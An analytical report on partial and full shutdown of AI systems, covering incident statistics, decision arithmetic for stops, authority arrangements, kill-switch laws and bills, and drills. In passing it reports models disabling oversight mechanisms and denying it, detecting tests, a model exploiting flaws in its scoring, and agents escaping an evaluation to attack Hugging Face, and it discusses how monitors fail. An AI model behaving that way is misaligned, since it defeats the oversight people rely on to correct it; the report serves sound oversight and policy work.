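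| Type of system | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Produces an output and takes no further steps | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 |
| **Total** | **506** | **126** |

Authority was missing if the means to stop the system existed but nobody had the power to use them or make the owner do so. For example, American courts relied for years on COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will offend again. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, but no institution had the job of reviewing or suspending it. Technology was missing in the case of the mall robot, which could not recognize the danger to the child in time.

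The pattern reverses for agentic systems. Fifteen of the 30 cases of missing technology involved vehicles, eight involved robots and six involved software agents. Giving someone the authority to stop a car doesn't help if nothing on board can detect the hazard. A water utility that lets an agent move valves should therefore first check that it has a working way to stop the agent. If the utility uses AI to predict which customers will pay late, it should first name a person who can suspend the program.

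### How much depends on the categories

Sorting the incidents took a good deal of judgment. The two models agreed in 91 percent of cases on whether AI was central and in 80 percent on what had stopped the system, but in only 60 percent on whether a stop had been feasible. Agreement on feasibility was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Much of the disagreement concerned companies that could have switched off their own systems but had no duty to. One reader might say that the company ignored an available stop, and another that nobody had the authority to require one. The models disagreed in this way on 273 of the 972 incidents. Perez settled disagreements by rules fixed in advance, and counted a stop as available when no other rule covered the case, which keeps down the count of missing stops. Agreement between the models did not guarantee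 a correct classification either, since Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed and changed the classification of five.

The split between missing authority and missing technology depends most on how deepfakes are coded. When people spread AI-generated content on platforms, the coding rules automatically counted the missing element as legal, because no law obliged the platform to remove the content. Someone else might say that the missing element was a reliable way to detect it. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases of missing authority. If those cases are left out, authority was missing in 175 of the remaining 301, or 58 percent. If they are counted as technical, authority's share of all 632 cases falls to 28 percent. Perez acknowledges that the finding depends heavily on this choice, so it only weakly supports the general claim that authority is usually what's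 missing.

The result for agentic systems doesn't have this problem, since changing the rule could only move more cases toward missing technology. But it covers only 35 incidents, Perez had not planned the comparison in advance, and the models were less consistent in judging how autonomous a system was. Still, a few mistakes would not reverse a split of 5 to 30.

The database also contains only what people reported. It seldom includes cases where an operator quietly stopped a faulty function before it hurt anyone, so the share of dangerous faults that nobody stops is probably below 80 percent across all AI systems.

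### How sure staff have to be

The 340 unused stops are a reason to ask how much evidence staff should wait for. A partial stop, like a fallback, makes acting less disruptive, so staff can act on less evidence, but it may not prevent all of the harm.

Suppose the water utility suspects that someone has tampered with its purchasing agent. Let p be the probability that the suspicion is right, in which case the utility will lose 100 unless it acts (all amounts are in thousands of dollars). Stopping the whole agent costs 20 in staff time and late deliveries and prevents the entire loss. Revoking just its bank credential costs 2 but prevents only 80 percent of the loss, because the agent could still order things the utility doesn't need. The expected cost, meaning the average if the same situation arose many times, is 20 for stopping the agent and 2 + 20p for revoking the credential.

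| Choice | Expected cost | If p = 10% | If p = 50% | If p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100p | 10 | 50 | 95 |
| Partial stop | 2 + 20p | 4 | 12 | 21 |
| Full stop | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If the utility can only stop the whole agent, it should do so when 100p is more than 20, so when p is above 20 percent. A partial stop is worthwhile when the 80p it saves is more than the 2 it costs, so when p is above 2.5 percent. Staff who can stop the payments alone can therefore act at an eighth of the probability that would justify a full stop if it were the only option. The full stop becomes better than the partial stop only when 2 + 20p is more than 20, so when p is above 90 percent.

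All this assumes that the partial stop works as well as staff think. Suppose it really prevents only 30 percent of the loss, because the agent responds to the missing credential by emailing the accounts department, which pays the bills by hand. At p = 50 percent, the expected cost of the partial stop is then

2 + 0.7 × 50 = 37,

against 20 for the full stop. Staff who trusted the 80 percent figure would have chosen the partial stop, expecting it to cost 12. With the true figure, the full stop is better at any probability above about 26 percent.

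The designer can also work out how effective the partial stop has to be. At p = 50 percent, it beats the full stop only if it prevents more than 64 percent of the loss. If staff don't know whether it would prevent 80 or 30 percent, they should be at least 68 percent confident in the higher figure before relying on it.

Watching the result closely makes the partial stop less risky. Suppose staff revoke the credential and keep checking for suspicious payments and orders. If the tampering is real, they notice after a further loss of 5 and stop the whole agent. The expected cost at p = 50 percent is 2 + 0.5 × (5 + 20) = 14.5, even with a poor partial stop. This works only when losses build up gradually. If the danger is a sudden release of chlorine, staff may not have time to order a full stop afterward, so they should choose it at the start unless they have good evidence that the partial stop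 will prevent the release.

### Where the probability comes from

The operator can roughly estimate p from a record of past alarms. Suppose someone tampers with the agent on 100 days out of 10,000. A monitor raises an alarm on 90 of those days, and also on 495 of the 9,900 normal days. Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, so after one alarm p is about 15 percent, which is high enough for the partial stop but not for the full one.

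If a second, independent monitor of the same quality also raises an alarm, the probability rises to about 77 percent, and the partial stop is still the better choice if it works as designed. A third independent alarm raises the probability to 98 percent, and staff should then stop the whole agent. A utility with no partial stop would have to let the agent continue after the first alarm.

This works only if the monitors are independent. Two programs that read the same log are hardly better than one, and if the agent can write to that log, both may be useless. In experiments that Perez cites, models disabled their oversight mechanisms and denied it when questioned. At least one monitor should therefore use data the agent can't alter, such as the bank's own list of payments.

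A series of small steps can be as dangerous as one alarming act and harder to notice. An agent might order slightly more chlorine each week, with a plausible reason every time. Perez cites a study in which a monitor caught about 95 percent of violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened. Perez doesn't say how often the monitor raised false alarms, which staff would need to know before letting it trigger a stop.

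People can also misread good evidence. In 2014, high-pressure alarms went off at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas. The operators attributed them to a familiar problem with water in the pipes, but the cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. A threshold set in advance helps because operators must then act on the reading, whatever they think caused it. The utility could decide, for example, that two different alarms within ten minutes always lead to a partial stop.

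There should also be a rule for missing evidence. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, a driver who ran over a warning charge on the track had to stop. If no further signal followed, the driver had to treat the silence as a sign of danger. Similarly, a utility that asks its supplier whether a strange valve command is genuine, and gets no reply for ten minutes, could treat the silence as a sign of danger and stop the function involved.

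Arnold and Scheutz are mainly concerned with timing in *The “big red button” is too late*. They object that proposals for AI stop buttons don't specify what level of risk justifies pressing one, and that the system may already have done the damage by the time someone does. They would rather test a system's decisions continually in simulations, without its knowledge, to catch violations before it commits them in the real world. Such tests could reveal a problem while p would otherwise still look low. However, the tests are harder to keep secret now that models often detect them, and the operator would still need a way to stop the system if they missed something.

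A wider stop needs evidence that the danger extends to everything being stopped. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in 2010, the US Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the order, partly because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then withdrew it and issued another to the same effect. Regulators had a stronger case for grounding every Boeing 737 MAX, because two crashes had involved the same design. China, Europe and the United States all grounded the plane before anyone had established the cause. A flaw in a shared AI model resembles the 737 MAX case, since it may affect every function that calls the model, while a bad instruction given to one agent resembles the oil rig case.

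### Who should hold the authority

The people who first notice a problem often cannot stop it. The table shows the usual arrangement, though this varies between organizations.

| Who | What they see first | What they can stop | Why they may choose badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-line staff | Equipment or patients not responding as they should | One function, if they have a control for it | They may misread the problem or fear blame |
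| Managers at the deployer | Effects across the organization, and what a stop would cost | Any function, tool or harness they run | They can't inspect the model, and they pay for the interruption |
| Developer | The same fault at many customers | The model, for one customer or for all | It loses revenue, and can't see what each customer depends on |
| Government | Threats and reports from many companies | What it can order others to stop | It may act late, or not know what else will stop |

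Refineries have faced a simpler version of this problem. US federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". A worker who sees a hazard has only the right to refuse a task they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury. California went further after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Since October 2017, its refineries have had to give every employee the authority to recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a safety hazard. The qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

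This lets anyone who sees a hazard raise it, and leaves the decision to somebody who knows how to shut the unit down safely. The rule, as published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, requires employers to write down what makes an employee qualified, test for it, and provide refresher training at least every three years. For a leak, they may isolate the leaking equipment instead of shutting down the whole process. After a partial or unplanned shutdown, a safety review must precede the restart and include an employee who currently works in that unit.

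A hospital could copy most of this. Any nurse who sees the triage AI rank chest pain too low could recommend stopping it, and the nurse in charge of the shift could order the stop. The hospital should also require an answer within a few minutes and a written reason for any refusal, or recommendations may pile up. But the nurse in charge can stop only the hospital's use of the model, whereas a refinery operator controls the whole unit. If the model is misranking patients in forty other hospitals because of the same fault, those hospitals or the developer would have to stop it there.

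People with the authority to order a stop may not use it. Pilots whose landing approach is unstable are supposed to break it off and fly around again, but Perez cites a finding that they do so in only about 3 percent of cases. Airlines have responded with automatic warnings that are hard to ignore. The utility could go further and have the partial stop happen automatically at the threshold. The function would then stay off unless the operator chose to turn it back on.

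Managers at the deployer are usually the right people to stop a whole agent, since they know what depends on it. But a deployer such as a hospital has to rely largely on the developer's account of the model, whereas an airline can use its own engineers and flight data to challenge an aircraft maker. The developer has an interest in keeping the model on, but it can see patterns that no customer can. Odd valve commands at one utility probably have a local cause, but if twenty utilities report them the day after an update, the developer should withdraw the update without waiting for each utility to investigate.

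When an agent depends on several companies, none of them can order the others to act. A coalition of security companies, internet registries and service providers formed to contain Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008. One participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". A utility can avoid this problem with its own suppliers by specifying in each contract who will stop what, how quickly, and at whose request. A-Team Insight, a financial technology publication, advises firms to decide in advance who may trigger an emergency stop and how staff should escalate a problem.

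Government authority suits dangers that reach beyond one company's customers. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage (TechRepublic, *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, 2026). The utility's partial stop is worth ordering at a probability of 2.5 percent, so waiting for deaths or damage would be far too late. As DW points out, a government order would still rely on private companies to cooperate, because they operate the systems.

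### The switch as a target

Letting more people stop a system also lets more people stop it without good reason. Greater Anglia, a British train operator, counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. But people may be slow to use a stop that is hard to find. After the death on the escalator in Somerville, the transit authority ran a campaign telling riders about the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, somebody used the stop within about two minutes, compared with more than twenty in February. This is only one case, but it is the kind of improvement one would hope to see from such a campaign.

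Skilled attackers may target the stop mechanism itself. The makers of the Triton malware did this when they targeted the safety controllers of the Saudi petrochemical plant. Anyone who controls those devices can shut the plant down or keep it running when it should stop. In 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government research institute that it connected to the malware, though no court has ruled on the connection.

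Disabling an AI system's stop command is probably a worse attack than triggering it. Staff notice at once when leak detection shuts off for no reason, but they may not notice for months that the command to shut it off no longer works.

Those who oppose requiring AI companies to build kill switches worry mainly about attackers triggering them. *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion piece in CyberScoop, calls such a switch a deliberately engineered vulnerability. It compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping a way in for the government. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip the next year. The piece argues that as banks, power grids and water systems come to rely on AI agents, a remote switch for those agents becomes a point of failure for the whole economy.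 Foreign governments might also refuse to run American agents that the US government could order shut down.

The CyberScoop piece concedes that its comparison between a kill switch and the Clipper Chip is imperfect, because the chip put private messages at risk while a kill switch puts the availability of a service at risk. That difference helps defenders, since a utility with a fallback can survive an interruption, but nobody can make a stolen message secret again. Developers also already have much of the power to shut down their models. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models from every customer, though no law had required it to build a switch to do so. A mandate would add people who can order a shutdown, and perhaps new channels for ordering it, which attackers would try to exploit. CyberScoop expects defenders to lose more often than not but does not estimate how often attackers would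 succeed.

The objection is strongest against a single switch that reaches every customer. In the purchasing example, an attacker who triggers the partial stop costs the utility 2, and one who triggers the full stop costs it 20. Someone who could stop a developer's model everywhere would impose such costs on thousands of organizations at once, when all of them would be looking for a substitute. That is a reason to guard the widest stops most heavily and to provide narrow ones so that people seldom need the wide ones.

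### More approval for wider stops

Any remote stop needs a check on who is ordering it. The agent that shut itself down for a stranger with a changed display name had no such check. Perez recommends verifying both the person's identity and their right to order that particular stop. An accounts clerk with a genuine login might be entitled to stop payments but not leak detection. The agent should have no part in the check and no way to disable the mechanism that carries out the order. At the utility, the clerk's command could go to the proxy that holds the agent's bank credential, and the agent would get no signal until its next payment failed.

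The utility can require two people to approve the widest stops. This makes an attack harder, but it also makes a necessary stop more likely to be late because somebody is asleep. Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance of stealing any one person's key, and each person has a 90 percent chance of answering within ten minutes.

| Who must approve | Chance that an attacker can order the stop | Chance of approval within ten minutes |
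|---|---|---|
| One named person | 1% | 90% |
| Both of two named people | 0.01% | 81% |
| Any two of four named people | 0.06% | 99.6% |

Letting any two of four people approve is clearly the best of these. But the figures are accurate only if the thefts and absences are unrelated. One convincing fake email might fool all four people, and a storm might cut off all their phones, so they should not all use the same kind of key or the same network. One person's order should be enough to trigger the narrower stops while that person waits for a second to approve.

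Many more people can be allowed to order a narrow stop. Perez imagines that an agent has let a connected oven overheat, and the only person in the kitchen is a child who has no account. Where an agent controls physical equipment, Perez would require a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password or training. For the utility's tank, a button beside the valve could cut off the AI and hand control to the simple controller. If a needless press causes a loss of 2 and a justified one prevents a loss of 80, the button is worth having if at least one press in 40 is justified.

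The utility can discourage pranks by recording who presses the button and penalizing those who had no reason to. London's railway byelaws similarly make it an offense to activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause". An operator who stops a function because of an alarm that later proves false had reasonable cause and should not be penalized. Otherwise the next operator will wait for more evidence than the decision calls for.

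The utility's rules might then look like this:

| Stop | Who may order it | Further approval |
|---|---|---|
| AI control of one valve | Anyone at the site | None |
| One function or tool | Any operator on shift | None, but the operator records a reason |
| The whole purchasing agent | The shift supervisor | A manager reviews it within an hour |
| Every AI function | Any two of four named managers | Built into the order |

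Lifting a stop should require at least as much approval as ordering it. If the stop covers more than one valve, lifting it should also involve someone who didn't order it. An attacker who could lift stops without approval could switch a compromised agent back on as fast as staff switched it off.

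## What laws and bills require

Few laws require anyone to be able to stop an AI system, and hardly any distinguish between stopping part of a system and stopping all of it. Several American proposals from 2026 make this distinction, but none has become law.

### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez surveyed 40 laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies whose main purpose is to govern AI. Perez found that only seven have binding provisions for stopping an AI system, which let a public authority order a stop, oblige a company to carry one out, or require designers to build in the ability to stop the system. The other 33 either ignore the subject or only make recommendations.

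Only three of the seven laws and bills apply to a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, one of two Korean laws, and Vietnam's law on AI. The rest apply to a service or its use. Under a Chinese regulation from 2023, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, and regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct the problem. California's AI Transparency Act requires a provider to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours if the customer alters the licensed system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated. The system keeps running for everyone else.

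The count probably understates how much law there is on partial shutdown. Perez leaves out measures against a single user because they don't stop the system for others, but a partial shutdown is supposed to keep the system running for others. For example, the same Chinese regulation lets a provider limit functions for a user who breaks the law. The survey also excludes rules for older activities that now use AI, so it omits the EU's trading rule, whose requirement for selective cancellation is more precise than any requirement in the seven it counts.

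### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

Under Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must enable the people overseeing the system to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The provider must also describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use, so a buyer such as a water utility can ask to see how the stop works before buying the system.

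The Act doesn't define a safe state or explain how to reach one. When the AI stops, one vendor might leave the inlet valve on the utility's storage tank where it was, which would be harmless if the valve was nearly closed but would overflow the tank if it was wide open. A second vendor might close the valve, and a third might hand control of it to a simpler controller. All three could call the result a halt in a safe state, so the utility should specify in the contract which one it needs.

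Article 14 requires a stop for each high-risk system, not for each function. If a utility buys valve control and leak detection as two high-risk systems, each needs its own stop. A vendor that sells ten functions as one system could apparently comply with a single button that stops all ten.

The list of high-risk uses includes AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Valve control could well qualify. The purchasing agent probably wouldn't, in which case the Act would not require a stop button for it, even if it paid suppliers twice. The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for critical infrastructure, to December 2027 at the latest, so operators need to confirm which date applies to them.

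### Who must act under the EU rules

Article 26(5) requires a deployer to suspend its use of a high-risk system if the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider or distributor, and the authorities, without undue delay. This is probably the Act's most useful provision for infrastructure, because the deployer can often act within minutes. But the deployer also judges whether the risk is serious enough, and it may be reluctant to suspend a system it depends on. The article refers to suspending the system, not a function, so a utility that stopped only valve control would presumably have to show that the functions it left on did not pose the same risk.

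National authorities can also act, but more slowly, and they may not operate the stop button themselves. Once an authority finds that a system presents a risk, it can require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. A recall can include disabling a system already in use.

The duty to provide that button can also move to a company less able to build it. Under Article 25, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it becomes the provider. If the utility rebuilt a vendor's valve controller and sold it to neighboring towns under its own name, it would have to give them a working stop button, even if the original developer still ran the model. The developer would have to cooperate with the utility and give it reasonable technical access, but Perez notes that the Act imposes these duties to help prove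 compliance, not to help stop the system.

The Commission has a separate power over general-purpose models, which many different products can use. Under Article 93(1)(c), it can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Restricting availability could mean something narrower than withdrawal, such as refusing new customers. But the clause doesn't mention functions or capabilities, and a full withdrawal would affect every utility whose products call the model.

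Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code commits them to taking similar steps on their own initiative, and each provider decides whether its model's risks are acceptable.

When several companies have to respond, the Act sets out whom each must inform but not who stops what first. Perez points out that it also doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running. The shortest deadline for reporting a serious incident is two days, for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so an operator could meet it long after a tank had overflowed.

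### Korea's emergency shutdown and Vietnam's law

Korea has the broadest emergency power of the three. Under its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.

The weakness of Korea's older law is that nobody has to build the shutdown in advance. The science minister can only recommend that companies adopt it, so an agency could ask for a stop that the company cannot carry out. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole government, with no agency in charge, would work in an emergency. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister, after an investigation, order a company to end a violation. It also funds research into how to implement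 the older law's shutdown.

Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the national law that most completely assigns responsibility for stopping AI. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly fix, temporarily suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, while deployers must record the incident and help. The authorities can also require a suspension or recall. A company could comply by repairing one function instead of suspending the system, but the law doesn't require it to choose the narrowest measure that would work.

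For systems already in use, companies have a year to comply, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance. During that time the authorities can have a system suspended if they find that it risks serious harm.

### SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act

No American law written specifically for AI lets an official stop a running system. California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report critical safety incidents. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 relied on export controls instead.

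SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown" covering the model, its training and every version of it under their control. Developers would have had to describe in advance the conditions for a shutdown and to take into account that it might disrupt critical infrastructure. A developer worried about disrupting hospitals could have delayed the shutdown, but the bill didn't require developers to have a milder option.

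The federal bill is more finely graded. U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would direct the Secretary of Homeland Security to require companies to be able to do four things:

- stop a model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

The secretary would also have to consider requiring a longer list of graduated measures, including slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling a single capability, and moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. The secretary would have to consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure as well, but could still decide to require only the four basic abilities. The bill therefore doesn't itself require companies to be able to disable a single capability, although Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch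 Act* presents this as a requirement.

If the water utility had given each function its own account, much as it can give each its own key, suspending one account could still stop only that function. The bill would not require the utility to set up separate accounts, because it covers only companies that offer a model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The model must also have taken more than $100 million of computing to develop. The bill would usually not cover the harness and its bank credential, where the utility can stop the payments most precisely.

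The secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a defined incident had occurred. The definition includes thresholds for deaths and damage, and also covers sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor, and a system acting against its operator's instructions in critical infrastructure. The order would have to be proportionate. The company would then preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Officials would verify that it had done so.

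A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary did not decide within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill doesn't set conditions for ending an order once the danger is over, or for returning the system to service in stages.

Incidents during structured testing don't count under the bill, even though a test led to it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face began inside an OpenAI evaluation and used a model the company had not released. The secretary might argue that the exception no longer applied once the agents left the test environment, but the bill's wording doesn't settle this.

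On November 26, 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Its Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants it passed before the current Congress ends. Otherwise someone will have to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both chambers and Lieu will be one of their leaders in the House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says states may move faster than Congress.

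### Other bills in Congress

The AI Emergency Button Act, from Republican Senator John Kennedy, would require any advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch but would let the company decide when to use it. On September 16, 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill. Fast-tracking needed every senator's consent, and Rand Paul, another Republican, objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). His objection prevented quick passage but did not defeat the bill.

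The Frontier Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Halting development doesn't by itself stop a model that a hospital is already using. The hospital would avoid a sudden interruption, but the halt wouldn't fix a fault in the model.

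WLRN also describes a planned bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, that would have the US standards institute NIST write guidelines for tracking AI agents and verifying who built them. These guidelines could make it easier to shut down one agent without stopping others, since that agent must first be identified.

### California's second attempt

On September 18, 2026, two years after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of whether California should require a kill switch. The order did not require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the order asked whether it was technically feasible to require a switch, with independent checks that it kept working.

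The resulting state report, published on November 16, recommends letting officials halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of it. Officials would not have to wait for an incident, as the secretary would under the federal bill. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, they would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The order would take effect before court review, though the developer could seek a temporary injunction. The state's emergency services office would investigate afterward.

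CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the power would apply when a company refused to contain a system itself. Companies would have to prepare containment plans with their cloud providers, covering how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. The newspaper adds that the state report describes a full shutdown as a last resort and models already running on independent servers as hard to disable.

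The least-restrictive rule comes closer to requiring a partial shutdown than anything in the federal bills, but it only helps if a narrower measure exists. In June, Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so under such a rule it could have correctly argued that withdrawing the models from everyone was the least restrictive measure available. The state would therefore also have to require companies to build narrower shutdown methods and show that they work.

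The recommendations are not binding. California legislators can start introducing bills on December 7, 2026. Al Bayan reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, intends to work with legislators to turn the recommendations into law.

California has also considered a much narrower stop. The PAUSE Act, a 2026 bill that did not pass, concerned companion chatbots, which people talk to for company. If a user expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours, the operator would have had to stop the chatbot from replying to that user until a human moderator had reviewed the case. The bill could be this specific because it dealt with one product and one danger, whereas the Kill Switch Act has to cover systems that do thousands of different jobs.

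The table compares the American proposals as they stood in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Narrowest stop it names | Who decides to use it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | A model, its training and all versions the developer controls | The developer | Vetoed |
| PAUSE Act (California, 2026) | A chatbot's replies to one user | The operator, when the legal conditions are met | Not passed |
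| AI Kill Switch Act | An account, user or pattern of use, with single capabilities only to be considered | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after an incident | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | A whole model, as Kennedy describes it | The developer | Fast-track request blocked |
| Frontier Act | A company's AI development | The commerce secretary | Introduced in the House |
| California's recommendations | The least restrictive measure that removes the threat | State officials, if the company refuses to act | Not binding |

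### Stopping AI at the data center

None of the instruments in force that Perez surveys covers the servers, processors or power supply that a deployed system runs on. A UK proposal would partly fill this gap by giving the government last-resort powers over data centers, but critics consider the proposal too blunt.

The criticism is fair if the power means closing a whole site. A large data center may serve a hospital, a bank and a retailer as well as the dangerous AI system, and closing the site would cut off all of them. A utility's fallback system might even run in the same building. The power could still be worth having for an AI system that doesn't respond to any other command. It would be easier to defend if data centers had to be able to cut off a single customer's machines and the government had to try that before closing the site.

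### The case for and against a legal power to stop AI

Supporters argue that people must keep the ability to shut down a system that escapes their control. MacKenzie, in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, calls the House bill a commonsense safeguard, and Kennedy says another congressional study would only delay action. Perez's incident study gives them some support, since in the incidents it covers, often nobody had the authority to stop a harmful system.

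The June order is a better argument for legislation, because the government relied on a law written for exports and disclosed no specific national security finding. Even Anthropic, which disputed the order, accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if it used a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts". A law can require evidence, proportionate measures, preserved records and a quick appeal.

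The Kill Switch Act might not have helped in June, because Amazon's way around the safeguards probably would not have met the Act's definition of an incident. In that case, the secretary could not have used the Act, and the government could still have used export controls, as it did. To prevent another improvised shutdown, Congress would also have to limit the government's other powers, such as export controls.

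Paul objects that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, asking, "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" The Kill Switch Act's thresholds partly address this, because few companies would have to build anything. But if a doctor's prescription software depends on a large developer's model, it would still stop when that model did. TechRepublic raises the same continuity problem for businesses. This is a reason to require narrow shutdowns and fallbacks, and it is a weaker objection to a bill that requires them.

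The penalties could also lead companies to shut down more than necessary. A company that defied an emergency order under the Act could be fined up to $20 million a day. The smallest company covered earns $500 million a year from its model, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. The bill has no matching penalty for stopping more than the order requires, so a company unsure whether suspending 200 accounts would be enough would have a strong reason to suspend everyone. Congress could reduce this pressure by protecting companies that carry out a narrow order in good faith and by requiring each order to list the functions or customers it does not affect.

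The opponents' warning that attackers could misuse a kill switch also favors laws that require narrow stops.

### What developers promise in writing

Developers' own safety policies mostly concern whether to build or release a model. Perez reviewed the policies of the three leading developers in effect on October 4, 2026, and found that none provides for halting a running model.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes three situations that depend on what competitors are doing, and Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two of them. Google DeepMind's policy is to assess a model's remaining risk before release and withhold the model if that risk is unacceptable. OpenAI promises to halt further development of a model that reaches its "Critical" level of danger until it has specified adequate safeguards. For a model that might act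 against its developers' wishes, OpenAI's policy relies on containment, such as restricting the model's permissions.

These promises leave room for interpretation. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company paused internal activities with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and moved the model into isolated test environments, but kept developing it. This partial stop may have been reasonable, but a reader of the policy might have expected OpenAI to stop developing the model altogether.

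OpenAI has since gone beyond what Perez found in its policy. It now has Control Room, which can stop a running model in research, and a rule to pause work after the most severe alerts, though neither is a commitment to customers.

Anthropic has also interrupted training without a written commitment to do so. In August 2026 it disclosed that in February it had rolled back part of a model's training after finding that the model was exploiting flaws in how it was scored, and that in April it had frozen some training environments. Neither step interrupted a service that customers were using.

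A customer that needs a narrow stop therefore has to negotiate for it. The water utility could ask its developer for a separate account for each function, and for a promise to suspend only the affected accounts when that would contain the danger. It could also ask for notice before any wider stop, unless the law or an emergency prevents this, and for access to the previous model version for a fixed period. A small utility may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, but it could join other utilities in asking for them or choose a developer that already offers them.

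## Testing that the stop works

A stop may go unused for years, and a fault in it can stay hidden all that time because nothing else depends on it. Staff can find such faults by using the stop in a drill. They will seldom learn from a vendor's documents whether the stop works. Perez cites a review of 30 deployed AI agents in which the developers of 25 had published no results from internal safety tests.

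### What to measure

Suppose the water utility wants to check that it can stop supplier payments while its nine other AI functions keep running. It builds a copy of its systems, connects the copy to a simulated bank and has the agent send payments steadily, since stopping an idle agent proves little. Staff write down the limits before the test.

| Measure | Limit for passing | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
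| Time from order to effect | 60 seconds | 42 seconds | Pass |
| Share of the target stopped | All 300 payments attempted after that | 300 blocked | Pass |
| Activity left elsewhere | No payment leaves the bank in the next 24 hours | One left at 2 a.m. | Fail |
| Other functions harmed | All nine stay within their normal ranges | All nine did | Pass |
| Time to restore | 30 minutes, with no invoice paid twice | 22 minutes, none paid twice | Pass |

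The utility failed the drill because the agent had scheduled a payment with the bank before the stop, and revoking the agent's credential did not cancel that payment. Staff should add a step to cancel scheduled payments through their own bank access, then repeat the drill.

Switching off the whole system would also have failed, even if it had stopped the payments in five seconds, because the other nine functions would have stopped too. Staff have to check what each of those functions produces as well as whether it is still running, because a pump scheduler that has lost its forecast may keep sending schedules based on zeros.

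The time limit for the stop should depend on how quickly the function can do harm and how much harm is acceptable. If a faulty agent could send $4,000 a minute and the utility can accept losing at most $4,000, the stop has to work within a minute. Carlucci and colleagues warn that delays in monitoring and intervention can make an otherwise valid control ineffective, and question whether a monitor that takes 30 minutes to report is quick enough for a fast-acting agent.

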